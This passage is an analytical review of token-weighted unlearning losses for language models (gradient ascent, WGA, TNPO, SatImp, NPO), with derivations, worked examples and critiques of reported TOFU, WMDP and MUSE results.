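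The second limitation is that the G-effect measures performance by likelihood. Lowering a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 changes its log-likelihood by the same amount as lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001, but nobody reading the model's answers would notice the second change. A strongly negative G-effect on the forget set can therefore come from further lowering the probability of tokens that the model has already forgotten.

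### Why GA keeps pushing on forgotten tokens

As noted earlier, Wang and colleagues trace most of GA's damage to the attention it gives to unlikely tokens. Writing its gradient in terms of probabilities shows how large the effect is. With p_t for the current probability of token t,

gradient of L_GA = Σ_t ∇ log p_t = Σ_t (1/p_t) · ∇p_t

The factor 1/p_t is about 1.05 for a token at 0.95, 2 for one at 0.5 and 100 for one at 0.01.

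∇p_t shrinks along with p_t, which offsets the factor 1/p_t. The gradient with respect to the token's own score is therefore 1 − p_t, which never exceeds 1. But it stays near 1 as the token's probability approaches zero, when it should fade.

Pushing down a token the model has already forgotten does harm, even though the token has little probability left to remove. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the squeezing effect, in which a negative update to a token with negligible probability barely changes that token but shifts probability from nearly all the others to whichever ones already dominate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which lists unlearning among the uses of negative gradients, finds that this distortion gets worse as the penalized answer becomes less likely.

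A small calculation reproduces the effect. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and treat their scores as the parameters. A step that lowers log p for one token reduces its score in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Likely tokens therefore gain the most. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
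|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The step against A does what unlearning is supposed to do, making A less likely and the alternatives more likely. The step against D removes less than one percentage point from D and about nine points from B and C, and all of that probability goes to A. In a language model, the same parameters produce the scores for many prompts, so a distortion like this can spread to text unrelated to the forget set. Under GA, steps like the one against D make up a growing share of training as more tokens reach low probabilities.

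### WGA, TNPO and WTNPO

The simplest remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by a power of its probability. Wang and colleagues call this weighted gradient ascent (WGA):

L_WGA = average over the forget set of Σ_t p_t^α · log p_t

The factor p_t^α is the forget weight, and α is a positive constant. Holding the weight fixed while differentiating gives

gradient of L_WGA = average of Σ_t p_t^α · (1/p_t) · ∇p_t = average of Σ_t p_t^(α−1) · ∇p_t

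With α = 1, the inverse-probability factor cancels, and training lowers the sum of the tokens' probabilities. With α above 1, likely tokens get more weight than unlikely ones, the reverse of GA. As α approaches 0, WGA turns back into GA. WGA's gradient is the same as that of Σ_t p_t^α/α, which cannot fall below zero, so WGA has a lower bound, which GA lacks, and it does not need a reference model.

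Holding the weight fixed matters in practice. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), which uses WGA as one of its four base methods, writes the loss for a single token as p^γ · log p, with γ in place of α. Differentiating the whole expression, including the weight p^γ, would give a push proportional to p^γ(1 + γ log p), which changes sign at p = e^(−1/γ). That is about 0.37 for γ = 1 and 0.82 for γ = 5. Below that point, training would make the forgotten token more likely again.

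Token-wise NPO (TNPO) keeps the NPO loss and applies it to tokens. For each one the loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p_t/p_ref,t)^β)

where p_ref,t is the token's probability under the reference model. The derivation for whole answers carries over unchanged, and the weight becomes

w_t = 2p_t^β / (p_t^β + p_ref,t^β)

Each token starts with a weight of 1, and its weight falls according to its own history, whatever has happened to the other tokens.

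TNPO inherits a problem from the reference model. A token that started at 0.05 and is still at 0.05 has a weight of 1, the same as a token that has stayed at 0.99. In terms of probabilities its gradient still carries a factor of 20, so the inverse-probability factor survives for tokens that the model never predicted well. Weighted TNPO, or WTNPO, adds WGA's factor to correct for this:

w_t = p_t^α · 2p_t^β / (p_t^β + p_ref,t^β)

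With α = 1, the weight of the token with probability 0.05 drops from 1 to 0.05, while the token with probability 0.99 keeps nearly all of its weight.

The actual push on a token's score is its weight multiplied by 1 − p. The table shows this push for a token that starts at 0.99:

| Current probability | GA | WGA, α = 1 | WGA, α = 5 | TNPO, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
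| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.067 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.000009 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000002 |

All four start with almost the same push, which is tiny because the probability of a token at 0.99 changes only slightly when its score changes. GA's push then keeps growing as p falls, while WGA's peaks at p = α/(α + 1), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.83 for α = 5, and then shrinks.

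### Forty tokens

Suppose every token in a forty-token answer has fallen from a probability of 0.95 to 0.85. The model has forgotten practically nothing, because each token is still its clear first choice and it would recite the answer word for word. But the probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of about 86, since (0.85/0.95)^40 is 0.012. With β = 0.5, NPO computes (0.012)^0.5 = 0.108 and a weight of 2 × 0.108/1.108, or about 0.20, so the forgetting gradient has already shrunk by four-fifths.

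TNPO with β = 4 compares each token's probability with its own starting value. For a token whose probability has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, (0.85/0.95)^4 = 0.64, which gives a weight of about 0.78. WGA with α = 5 gives the same token a weight of 0.85^5, or about 0.44, which is 57% of its starting weight of 0.77. Forgetting continues under both losses.

However, this example depends on the choice of β. When all n tokens of an answer fall by the same factor, NPO with exponent β gives the same weight as TNPO with exponent nβ. NPO with β = 0.1 would therefore also give the forty tokens a weight of 0.78, the same as TNPO with β = 4. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes 0.1 as NPO's default setting. So the example shows that NPO's speed depends on length, but it doesn't yet show that tokens need separate weights, because dividing by length, as SimNPO does, could also fix the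 problem.

Separate weights are useful when the model forgets some tokens of an answer before others. For example, if all forty tokens of an answer start at a probability of 0.95 and one falls to 0.001, NPO still gives them all the same weight, which is 0.67 with β = 0.1 and 0.06 with β = 0.5. With the lower β, it keeps pushing on the forgotten token, about twenty times as hard as on each of the others, because the push is proportional to 1 − p. With the higher β, it nearly stops pushing on all forty, including the thirty-nine that the model hasn't forgotten. No single weight can stop the push on one token and continue it on the rest. SimNPO has the same problem because its weight depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.80 here, so the weight would be the same if every token were at 0.80. TNPO and WGA reduce the forgotten token's weight nearly to zero and hardly change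 the others.

Whether training should continue on the other thirty-nine tokens is less clear. If the forgotten token was the birthplace and the rest are words such as "the author was born in", NPO with β = 0.5 has stopped at a sensible point, whereas a token weight would go on to suppress ordinary English. A similar problem arises when a name spans several tokens. A model that no longer produces the first half of a city's name may still complete the name with near certainty when given that half, because any model that has learned the city's name can do so. TNPO and WGA then keep suppressing the second half. Both use saturation weighting, but only importance weighting would distinguish the fact from the words around it. Wang and colleagues examined the weights of individual tokens and found them hard to interpret.

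### How the token weights did on TOFU

Wang and colleagues tested these losses on all three TOFU splits with Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and Llama-2-7B. Both models date from 2023. Every method used the same KL retain term. Their main score was extraction strength (ES), which comes from comparing the model's own continuation of an answer with the true one. Give the model the prompt and the first k tokens of the answer, let it write the rest by always choosing its most likely next token, and find the smallest k at which it reproduces the remainder exactly. Then

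ES = 1 − k/|y|

where |y| is the length of the answer. A model that needs five tokens of a twenty-token answer before it can finish it scores 0.75.

The case for this score comes from earlier work by a group that included two of the same researchers. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared five measures of memory under four kinds of attack: prompts designed to get around the unlearning, readouts from the model's middle layers, brief retraining, and random changes to some of the target tokens. They argued that a good measure should rank models in roughly the same order before and after an attack, and ES did this most reliably. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, also places ES among the four best measures of knowledge in its own evaluation. A stable order means that a model with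 a lower ES is likely to remain the one that reveals less, though the knowledge may still be there.

The same 2024 paper offers a way to compare two methods when one forgets more and the other retains more. It mixes the parameters from before and after unlearning,

θ_mix = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after

and adjusts a until every method has recovered the same performance on retain data. The remaining difference is in how much each has forgotten. Wang and colleagues used this procedure to choose the settings for their losses, so they did not give the new methods an advantage simply by letting them forget less.

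For Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, the results were:

| Forget loss | ES, retain set (high is better) | ES, forget set (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.175 | 0.076 |
| WGA | 0.471 | 0.005 |
| TNPO | 0.502 | 0.016 |

WGA and TNPO retain nearly three times as much as NPO by this measure, and they leave much less to extract from the forget set. A loss that was only gentler than NPO would have improved retention but left more of the forget set extractable.

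The first column makes NPO look more destructive than it was. ES requires an exact continuation, so a single wrong word near the end of an answer makes the score very low. For example, a model that can recite a twenty-token retain answer except for its eighteenth token must be given the first eighteen tokens before it can finish, so it scores 0.1. NPO's 0.175 means that the model lost most of its ability to recite the retain answers verbatim, but it may still be able to state many of the facts in them. The forget scores also look better than they should, because changing one common word can lower ES without removing the fact.

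This is also the setting where forget quality reverses the order, with a log p-value of −32.1 for TNPO, unchanged from before unlearning, and about −10 for NPO. These values are easier to judge as distances, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 200 questions, the usual approximation gives a gap of about 0.40 for TNPO and 0.23 for NPO. A model passes at the 0.05 level if its gap is below roughly 0.14, so none of these models passes, but the TNPO model is nearly twice as far from the retrained model as the NPO model is.

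Wang and colleagues reply that they aim for full removal, whereas forget quality measures influence removal. This is a fair answer for hazardous knowledge, but it is less satisfactory for privacy erasure, since NPO left the model closer to a retrained one by this test. The test gives the same p-value whether the truth ratios are too low or too high, so TNPO may have pushed them past those of the retrained model until they were equally far away on the other side. TNPO's low ES makes this the more likely explanation, but the p-value alone cannot confirm it.

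The results are also weak evidence about which token weight is best. In the tests of SimNPO, Llama-2-7B predicted the answers in TOFU's forget set with an average probability of about 0.99 before unlearning. When p_ref is close to 1, TNPO's weight is approximately 2p^β/(1 + p^β), which depends only on the current probability p, as WGA's does. WTNPO's weight becomes 2p^(α+β)/(1 + p^β), which also depends only on p. On TOFU, the three losses therefore differ mainly in how steeply the weight falls as p decreases. The similar results for WGA and TNPO suggest that a reference model is unnecessary there.

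TNPO and WGA would differ more on knowledge from pretraining, where a model may predict some of the relevant tokens well and others only moderately. Suppose the key token of a hazardous answer starts with a probability of 0.3. TNPO gives it a weight of 1, and WGA with α = 5 gives it 0.002. WGA would then hardly lower the token's probability, even though the model would produce it in about three of every ten sampled answers. With α = 1, its weight would be 0.3. A value of α tuned on TOFU's memorized answers may therefore be far too high for other data.

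Later researchers have kept token weighting but changed the weights. *CALIBURN* proposes a weight that also rises with the token's probability. It also objects that NPO and SimNPO divide by a quantity that stays fixed during training, though TNPO's p_ref is fixed too. *Unlearning What Matters* adds a second weight, or a hard selection of tokens, to GA, WGA, NPO and RMU. There is also reason to doubt how well any of these losses works outside TOFU. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning in models deployed as agents and includes an implementation of WGA, reports that no published method it evaluated demonstrably removed the target secret.

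### Is WGA a form of early stopping?

Wang and colleagues say that WGA works much like early stopping. That makes WGA seem less impressive, since stopping early is also the obvious remedy for GA's collapse.

A simplified calculation shows how abrupt the stop can be. It follows one token that starts at a probability of 0.99, lets only that token's score change, and counts small steps of equal size. Reaching 0.5 takes about 103 steps under GA, 108 under WGA with α = 1 and 157 with α = 5. The losses differ much more after that. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 3 more steps under GA, 13 with α = 1 and about 26,000 with α = 5. No unlearning run lasts that long, so with α = 5 a single token's probability effectively stops falling somewhere between 0.5 and 0.1.

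Stopping each token separately has advantages over stopping the whole run. Zhang and colleagues found that the best step at which to stop GA varied from task to task. It presumably varies from token to token as well, and WGA lets each token stop when it reaches a low probability. Training can also continue after the forgetting has stopped, so the retain term can repair some of the earlier damage. If the retain term makes a forgotten token likely again, the token regains its weight and WGA pushes its probability back down.

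These advantages are plausible, but the comparison with NPO does not measure them. A direct test would run GA with the same retain term, stop it at the best step, match its retention to WGA's, and compare what each forgot. Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper gives some reason to expect a close result. With retention matched, they found that careful tuning greatly improved the older GA variants and could put them ahead of many newer methods. They also present a case in which GA forgot more and NPO retained more, but NPO did better once retention was equal, so tuning does not remove every difference between losses.

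ES can also miss knowledge that remains when a token's probability stops falling at a moderate level, because ES depends only on the model's most likely next token. Suppose the token that names a birthplace falls from 0.99 to 0.3 and a wrong name rises to 0.4. The most likely answer is now wrong, so ES falls as though the model had forgotten the birthplace, but about a third of sampled answers will still give the right name. In a real model, training on the other tokens may lower this token's probability further, because they all share the same parameters. The calculation ignores that effect, so it can't show how often tokens get stuck at such levels. But a large α makes this more likely, and a developer using WGA should sample repeatedly from the unlearned model before trusting a low ES.

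## Should weight go to what the model still remembers or to what carries the fact?

WGA and TNPO weight each token by how well the model still predicts it, regardless of whether the token helps state the fact to be forgotten. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this saturation weighting from importance weighting, which favors the tokens that carry the fact. The paper compares the two and then combines them in a loss called SatImp.

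### Two weights and a set of hand labels

Testing importance weighting requires deciding which tokens matter, so Yang and colleagues labelled the tokens of TOFU's answers by hand as important or unimportant. Four team members reviewed each question and answer, and a label stood if at least two agreed. In one example, the question is which universities the invented author Hina Ameen attended to study geology, and the answer is that she took her first degree at the University of Karachi and her later ones at Cambridge. Words such as "Karachi" and "Cambridge" carry that fact, while the answer's phrase "proceeded to obtain her" would fit almost any biography.

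With c for a constant below one half, the importance weight is

w_t = 1 − c if token t is a key token, and c otherwise

The default is c = 0.3, which gives key tokens a weight of 0.7 and the rest 0.3. These weights stay fixed throughout training. The saturation weight follows the token's current probability p_t instead:

w_t = p_t / (p_t + τ)

With the default τ = 1, a token's weight is 0.50 when the model gives it a probability of 1, 0.09 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 at 0.01. This is exactly half of TNPO's weight with β = 1 when the reference model gives the token a probability of 1.

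The two weights tend to fall on different tokens because key tokens are usually among the less likely ones. Yang and colleagues ranked the tokens of each answer from most to least likely and divided each key token's rank by the number of tokens, so a key token in 15th place out of 20 scores 0.75. Over the whole of training, high scores were more common than low ones. This makes sense because grammar and the question make many words easy to predict, but a model must have learned about the author to produce "Karachi".

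The conflict is slight at the start, when tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 have saturation weights of 0.49 and 0.50. But if the probability of "Karachi" falls to 0.1 and that of "University" stays at 0.95, their saturation weights become 0.09 and 0.49, while their importance weights are still 0.7 and 0.3. Saturation weighting then acts mainly on "University", which doesn't reveal the fact, while importance weighting still acts mainly on "Karachi", which the model has largely forgotten.

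### What the labels changed

Yang and colleagues first compared the weights on TOFU's 1% split, using GA without retain data. The table gives ES on the retain set (higher is better), then on the forget set (lower is better). The last row is for the product of the two weights, with c = 0.4.

| Weight | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GA) | 0.182 / 0.037 | 0.396 / 0.058 |
| Importance | 0.166 / 0.045 | 0.408 / 0.092 |
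| Saturation | 0.128 / 0.006 | 0.386 / 0.057 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.171 / 0.033 | 0.428 / 0.065 |

In these results, importance weighting retains better and saturation weighting forgets more completely on both models, which is the reverse of what the paper's text says. Neither weight clearly improves on plain GA, and on Phi-1.5 importance weighting is worse than GA at both forgetting and retention. Combining the weights gives better retention than either one alone, but it forgets less than saturation weighting does.

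The text's claim better fits the runs with a retain term. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, importance weighting gives a retain-set ES of 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the simplest saturation weight, p_t. Both methods reduce forget-set ES to almost zero. On the 1% split, saturation weighting does better on both scores.

However, this comparison changes two things at once. Saturation weights fall as the model forgets, which limits the damage, while fixed weights leave GA without a stopping point. To find out whether key tokens deserve more weight, it is better to add the labels to a loss that already levels off. Yang and colleagues ran this test too, with NPO, although it appears only in their appendix. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, where ES was about 0.85 on both sets before unlearning:

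| Weight on key tokens / on others | GA with retain term | NPO with retain term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.307 / 0.000 | 0.691 / 0.289 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.364 / 0.000 | 0.679 / 0.204 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.371 / 0.000 | 0.692 / 0.165 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.352 / 0.000 | 0.723 / 0.218 |

With NPO, moving from equal weights to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers forget-set ES and slightly raises retention. Phi-1.5 shows the same pattern on this split. The gain is smaller on the 10% split, and on the 1% split forget-set ES gets slightly worse for both models. So importance weighting seems to help a little once another mechanism limits the forgetting.

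With GA, which tokens get the weight hardly matters compared with the overall strength of the forgetting term. Giving every token a weight of 0.5 only halves the strength of GA, yet it retains 0.364, compared with 0.206 for full-strength GA with the same retain term. Any loss whose weights are mostly below 1 gets some of this benefit, whichever tokens it favours.

The first row also reveals a problem with the score. In those runs the loss never acted directly on key tokens, but ES still fell from 0.85 to 0.29 with NPO and to zero with GA. The model may have lost the facts too, because all tokens share the same parameters. But ES also falls when the model loses only the wording around a fact, and the score does not distinguish the two. This makes it a poor test of importance weighting, which is meant to remove the fact and spare the wording. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning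 What to Forget*, favour tests that use paraphrases and judge the meaning of an answer. They report that true labels substantially improve the balance between forgetting and retention. Their method's forget loss has a lower bound, so it too combines a limit on forgetting with a choice of tokens.

### Replacing the labels with likelihood

Labelling by hand is too slow for real use. Since key tokens tend to be unlikely, Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with a function of likelihood and simplified the saturation weight to match:

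SimSat: w_t = p_t^β

SimImp: w_t = (1 − p_t)^β

SimSat is WGA under another name, with β for the exponent.

SimImp matches the hand labels much less closely. A token can be unlikely because it carries a fact, because several other words would also fit, or because the model has already forgotten it. In the last case, SimImp raises the weight when it should fall. Multiplying the SimImp weight by the usual 1 − p_t gives a push of (1 − p_t)^(β+1). With β = 1, this is 0.0001 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.98 for a token with probability 0.01. SimImp therefore makes GA's main fault worse, while the hand labels do not because their weights never change.

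Yang and colleagues used the two formulas to test how sharply the weights should vary. A β near zero makes all the weights nearly equal, and a large β concentrates them on tokens at one extreme. The table shows ES on the retain and forget sets for Llama-2-7B, using GA with a retain term:

| β | SimSat, 1% split | SimSat, 5% split | SimImp, 1% split | SimImp, 5% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.440 / 0.060 | 0.277 / 0.000 | 0.440 / 0.075 | 0.172 / 0.000 |
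| 1 | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.665 / 0.000 | 0.511 / 0.222 | 0.314 / 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.823 / 0.097 | 0.672 / 0.013 | 0.729 / 0.558 | 0.386 / 0.000 |

They conclude that a larger β improves retention and weakens forgetting under both formulas. This holds on the 1% split, but on the 5% split SimSat achieves nearly all of its gain by β = 1, and SimImp retains little at any β.

Run length probably explains why SimImp's results differ between the splits. With batches of 16 and five epochs, the 1% split gives about 15 training steps and the 5% split about 60. With β = 5, SimImp's push on a token with probability 0.99 is about a trillionth, so little changes in 15 steps. In a longer run, some tokens become unlikely, their weights jump, and the damage spreads. SimImp's retention of 0.729 on the 1% split therefore looks good because the model has forgotten rather little.

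Without retain data, no value of β helped on the larger splits. Retain-set ES ended below 0.04 for both formulas and both models.

### Hard selection

Soft weights give every token some share of the forgetting. The alternative is to choose a fraction of the tokens in each answer, give those a weight of 1 and ignore the others. Yang and colleagues tried this with the least likely tokens, the most likely tokens and a random selection.

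On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B and a retain term, unlearning the least likely half of the tokens brought forget-set ES to zero but left only 0.34 on the retain set. Unlearning the most likely half kept 0.72 on the retain set and 0.71 on the forget set, so the model had forgotten very little. This is expected because the likeliest tokens get the smallest updates, and a token whose probability starts to fall drops out of the selection. Expanding the selection to the most likely 80% kept 0.56 on the retain set and brought the forget set to zero. SimSat with β = 1 kept 0.66 on the retain set and left almost nothing to extract from the forget set.

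Yang and colleagues conclude that soft weights are better than hard selection. Their test supports this when tokens are selected by likelihood, but hard selection might do well with a better measure of which tokens carry the fact. *Unlearning What Matters*, for example, keeps the top 20% of tokens by an importance score that does not rely on likelihood alone.

Selecting the most likely tokens made training smoother and revealed three stages. The model first forgot the target data quickly, then recovered some of what it had lost on the retain set, and finally forgot more of everything. Yang and colleagues recommend stopping in the second stage, since the later forgetting mostly harms utility.

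### Tokens, groups, examples or batches

The next test varied how many tokens share a weight. Besides separate weights for tokens and for whole examples, Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of average. For group weights, they sorted an answer's tokens by weight, divided them into groups and gave each group its mean. For batch weights, they averaged the example weights across a batch. These are the results of SimSat with β = 0.7 on Llama-2-7B, again with a retain term:

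| Unit that shares a weight | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.636 / 0.000 | 0.660 / 0.001 |
| Group | 0.529 / 0.000 | 0.605 / 0.001 |
| Example | 0.553 / 0.148 | 0.728 / 0.183 |
| Batch | 0.442 / 0.135 | 0.631 / 0.172 |

Token weights are best on the 5% split. On the 10% split, example weights retain more but leave far more of the forget set extractable.

However, the runs seem to differ in more than the unit being weighted. As β approaches zero, all the weights approach 1, so the four versions should become the same loss. But with SimImp at β = 0.01 on the 1% split, adding the retain term raised retention from 0.396 to 0.440 with token weights and only from 0.3876 to 0.3883 with example weights. The code may have averaged the forget loss over tokens in some runs and summed it in others, and summing would make the retain term relatively weaker. This difference may explain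 part of the advantage of token weights.

Without a retain term, the order reverses. On the 5% split, SimSat with token weights scored zero on both sets, while example weights scored 0.18 on the retain set and 0.12 on the forget set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that token-wise methods tend to over-forget without retain data. This is probably because token weights can keep suppressing ordinary words after the fact is gone, and only the retain term can teach the model those words again.

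### SatImp

SatImp multiplies the two simple weights:

w_t = p_t^β1 · (1 − p_t)^β2

The first factor removes weight from tokens that the model has forgotten, and the second removes it from tokens that the model is sure of. To find where the weight peaks, take its logarithm, β1 log p + β2 log(1 − p), and set the derivative to zero:

β1/p − β2/(1 − p) = 0, so p = β1/(β1 + β2)

Yang and colleagues use β1 = 5 and β2 = 1 on TOFU, so the weight peaks at 0.067 when the probability is 5/6, or about 0.83. It falls to 0.0095, about a seventh of the peak, at a probability of 0.99, and to about a sixty-seventh of the peak at 0.999.

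This delays the forgetting of strongly memorized text. The push includes another factor of 1 − p_t, so it is reduced twice for a token the model predicts confidently. The next table extends the single-token calculation used for WGA and shows how many steps it takes to bring the token's probability down to 0.5. SatImp's weight is scaled here to peak at 1, since the learning rate can make up for a smaller overall scale.

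| Starting probability | GA | WGA, exponent 5 | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 51 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 103 | 157 | 385 |
| 0.999 | 1,005 | 1,071 | about 34,000 |

In a real model, unlearning the neighbouring tokens also lowers this token's probability, so the actual delay will be shorter. SatImp does make the model forget on TOFU, where the average starting probability is about 0.99. But a passage that the model reproduces with near certainty, such as a famous text that appeared many times in its training data, could take much longer to forget than the TOFU results suggest. For such a passage, a developer would have to reduce β2, which moves SatImp back toward WGA.

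The second factor is meant to reflect importance, and at first it partly does. A key token at 0.95 gets about four times the weight of a common word at 0.99. But the preference reverses as the key token falls. When the key token is at 0.3 and the common word at 0.83, the common word gets about 39 times as much weight. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) makes a related objection, that SatImp's confidence values are not enough to identify informative content. In an example from TOFU, Yüce and colleagues found that SatImp gave substantial weight both to the tokens carrying the fact and to those that only provide structure.

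### How SatImp did in tests

On TOFU, with a retain term and Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues report these ES scores on the retain and forget sets:

| Forget loss | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.669 / 0.106 | 0.579 / 0.109 | 0.642 / 0.095 |
| SimNPO | 0.784 / 0.287 | 0.676 / 0.202 | 0.601 / 0.170 |
| WGA, exponent 1 | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.665 / 0.000 | 0.647 / 0.003 |
| WGA, exponent 2 | 0.805 / 0.068 | 0.663 / 0.001 | 0.673 / 0.002 |
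| SatImp | 0.803 / 0.058 | 0.688 / 0.003 | 0.667 / 0.015 |

SatImp and WGA are both clearly better than NPO by this measure, but the difference between them is much less certain. The paper gives WGA's exponent as 2, yet the Llama-2-7B scores in its main comparison match the run with an exponent of 1. The run with an exponent of 2 appears only in the sharpness tests. It is about level with SatImp on the 1% split, slightly behind on the 5% split and ahead on both scores on the 10% split.

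Differences of 0.02 may also be noise. SimSat and SimImp with β = 0.01 are both almost plain GA, yet on the 5% split they retained 0.277 and 0.172, while GA retained 0.206. Those runs had lost most of the text they were meant to retain, so they may vary more than the stable ones, but a single run of each loss is not enough to rank SatImp above WGA.

SatImp's small weights may also have helped it. They never exceed 0.067, so if λ was 1, as it was for WGA, the retain term had far more influence relative to the forgetting term. Just halving GA's weights improved retention a good deal. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each loss.

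The results differ again on forget quality. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, the p-value is 0.05 for NPO and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for SatImp, and SatImp's value is lower than the model's before unlearning. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that SatImp has gone past the retrained model, and they consider forget quality unsuitable for judging unlearning. Given the low ES, SatImp probably did overshoot, but as with TNPO, that counts against the loss if the goal is to remove the data's influence.

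Results for SatImp from other groups are mixed at best. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, but in the BalDRO experiments plain SatImp did worse than NPO on both forgetting and utility. Yang and colleagues themselves describe SatImp as sensitive to its parameters, so different settings could explain part of this gap.

WMDP provides both its worst result and its best. Yang and colleagues ran each loss on Zephyr-7B-beta, an older open model, for 125 steps with the settings from TOFU. The table shows accuracy on biology, cybersecurity and MMLU in that order, and guessing gives 25% on all three:

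| Forget loss | Without retain term | With retain term |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.6 / 39.2 / 58.5 | 64.6 / 39.2 / 58.5 |
| NPO | 52.6 / 46.2 / 56.1 | 26.5 / 30.7 / 44.3 |
| WGA | 24.7 / 26.2 / 29.6 | 25.9 / 29.9 / 48.1 |
| RMU | 24.8 / 29.6 / 31.9 | 34.9 / 35.8 / 55.2 |
| SatImp | 24.7 / 24.6 / 32.0 | 26.0 / 28.2 / 53.9 |

The paper calls SatImp's unlearning in the first column exceptional. SatImp lowered accuracy on both hazardous subjects to the level of guessing, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 32.0%, which removed about four-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. A model with that much damage would answer most exam questions wrongly, whether or not they were about hazardous subjects. With NPO, the model kept its general ability but forgot little.

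SatImp looks much better in the second column. Its biology score is close to guessing and its cybersecurity score is not far above that, while its MMLU score has dropped by fewer than five points. RMU keeps slightly more general ability but also much more of the hazardous knowledge. However, Yang and colleagues say the retain set comes from MMLU. If they trained on MMLU questions, the MMLU scores would overstate how much general ability survived for every method in the column.

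On MUSE's news articles, SatImp and WGA with a retain term both reduced knowledge of the forget set to zero, far below a retrained model's score. SatImp's privacy score of 50.5 was better than WGA's 97.5 but still well above the target of zero. Retained knowledge was almost the same, at 36.1 for SatImp and 35.5 for WGA.

### What do NPO's weights favour?

Yang and colleagues also examined the weights in NPO and SimNPO during training and found that both give more weight to answers with higher likelihood. They therefore classify both losses as saturation weighting, and say that this contradicts an earlier suggestion by Wang and colleagues that NPO concentrates on key tokens. Qizhou Wang and Bo Han worked on both papers.

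Wang and colleagues had earlier asked whether NPO's weights do anything beyond early stopping. For each forget example, they computed the G-effect of GA on the forget set and on other data, and compared it with the weight that NPO gave the example. Larger weights tended to go to examples whose unlearning did little harm to other data. They took this as a sign that NPO favours the right examples, though they noted that the same examples also contributed less to forgetting. With β = 1, however, some examples whose unlearning did a lot of damage had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and such errors were more common early in training.

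These findings can both be true. NPO is saturation weighting by construction, and it cannot favour a key token over its neighbours because they share one weight. The pattern that Wang and colleagues saw could follow from the size of the gradients. If the model still predicts every token of an answer at 0.99, the GA gradient on each token's logit is only 0.01 in size. Unlearning that answer then has little immediate effect on the forget set or anything else, but NPO gives it a high weight because its probability has not fallen. This would also explain why the favoured examples contributed less to forgetting. Showing that NPO selects harmless examples as such would require comparing examples with the same current likelihood and the same NPO weight under a different reference model, which neither paper does.

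Wang and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that TNPO often doesn't favour key tokens, though in principle it could. In an answer saying that an invented author won the "illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO gave low weights to some of the tokens in that phrase, including the first part of "Irwin", and a fairly high weight to "his". Wang and colleagues left open whether this is a flaw in the weights or a difference between what matters to a model and what matters to a human reader.

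## Can a method find the tokens that carry the fact?

One TOFU question asks which genre the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in. The answer to be forgotten is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". Only "Love Inspired" states the fact, because the question already contains the name and nationality, and the other words would suit almost any novelist. A loss that lowers the probability of every token also makes phrases like "wrote in the genre of" less likely. The same parameters produce these phrases in answers about other authors, so the model also gets worse on the retain set.

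Yang and colleagues marked the important words by hand, which is too slow for a large forget set. *Unlearning What Matters* gives a theoretical reason to look for them automatically. It assumes that the average gradient of a key token points only in directions that remove the fact, while the average gradients of all other tokens are orthogonal to those directions. Under this assumption, training only on the K key tokens in an answer of T tokens improves the ratio of useful to harmful gradient by a factor of roughly T/K, or about five when four of twenty tokens are key. Real gradients don't separate so cleanly, because all the tokens share parameters. The argument also doesn't show how to find the key tokens.

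### Why likelihood is a poor guide

The simplest automatic rule, which SimImp uses, gives more weight to unlikely tokens. But this rule ignores how the model distributes the remaining probability among other tokens. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5 at two places in an answer. At the first, the other half goes to a single synonym, such as "mostly" for "predominantly". At the second, it is spread over thousands of names. SimImp gives both places the same weight, although the second is more likely to hold a fact.

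Entropy does distinguish them. For the token at position t it is

H_t = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the model's probability for v at that position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a probability of 0.5 for the correct one, H_t can be anywhere from 0.69, when one rival takes the other half, to 6.45, when all the rivals share it equally. Koh and colleagues, in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, argue that informative tokens should therefore have high entropy. A function word such as "the" usually has few competitors, while a name such as "Carmen" has many.

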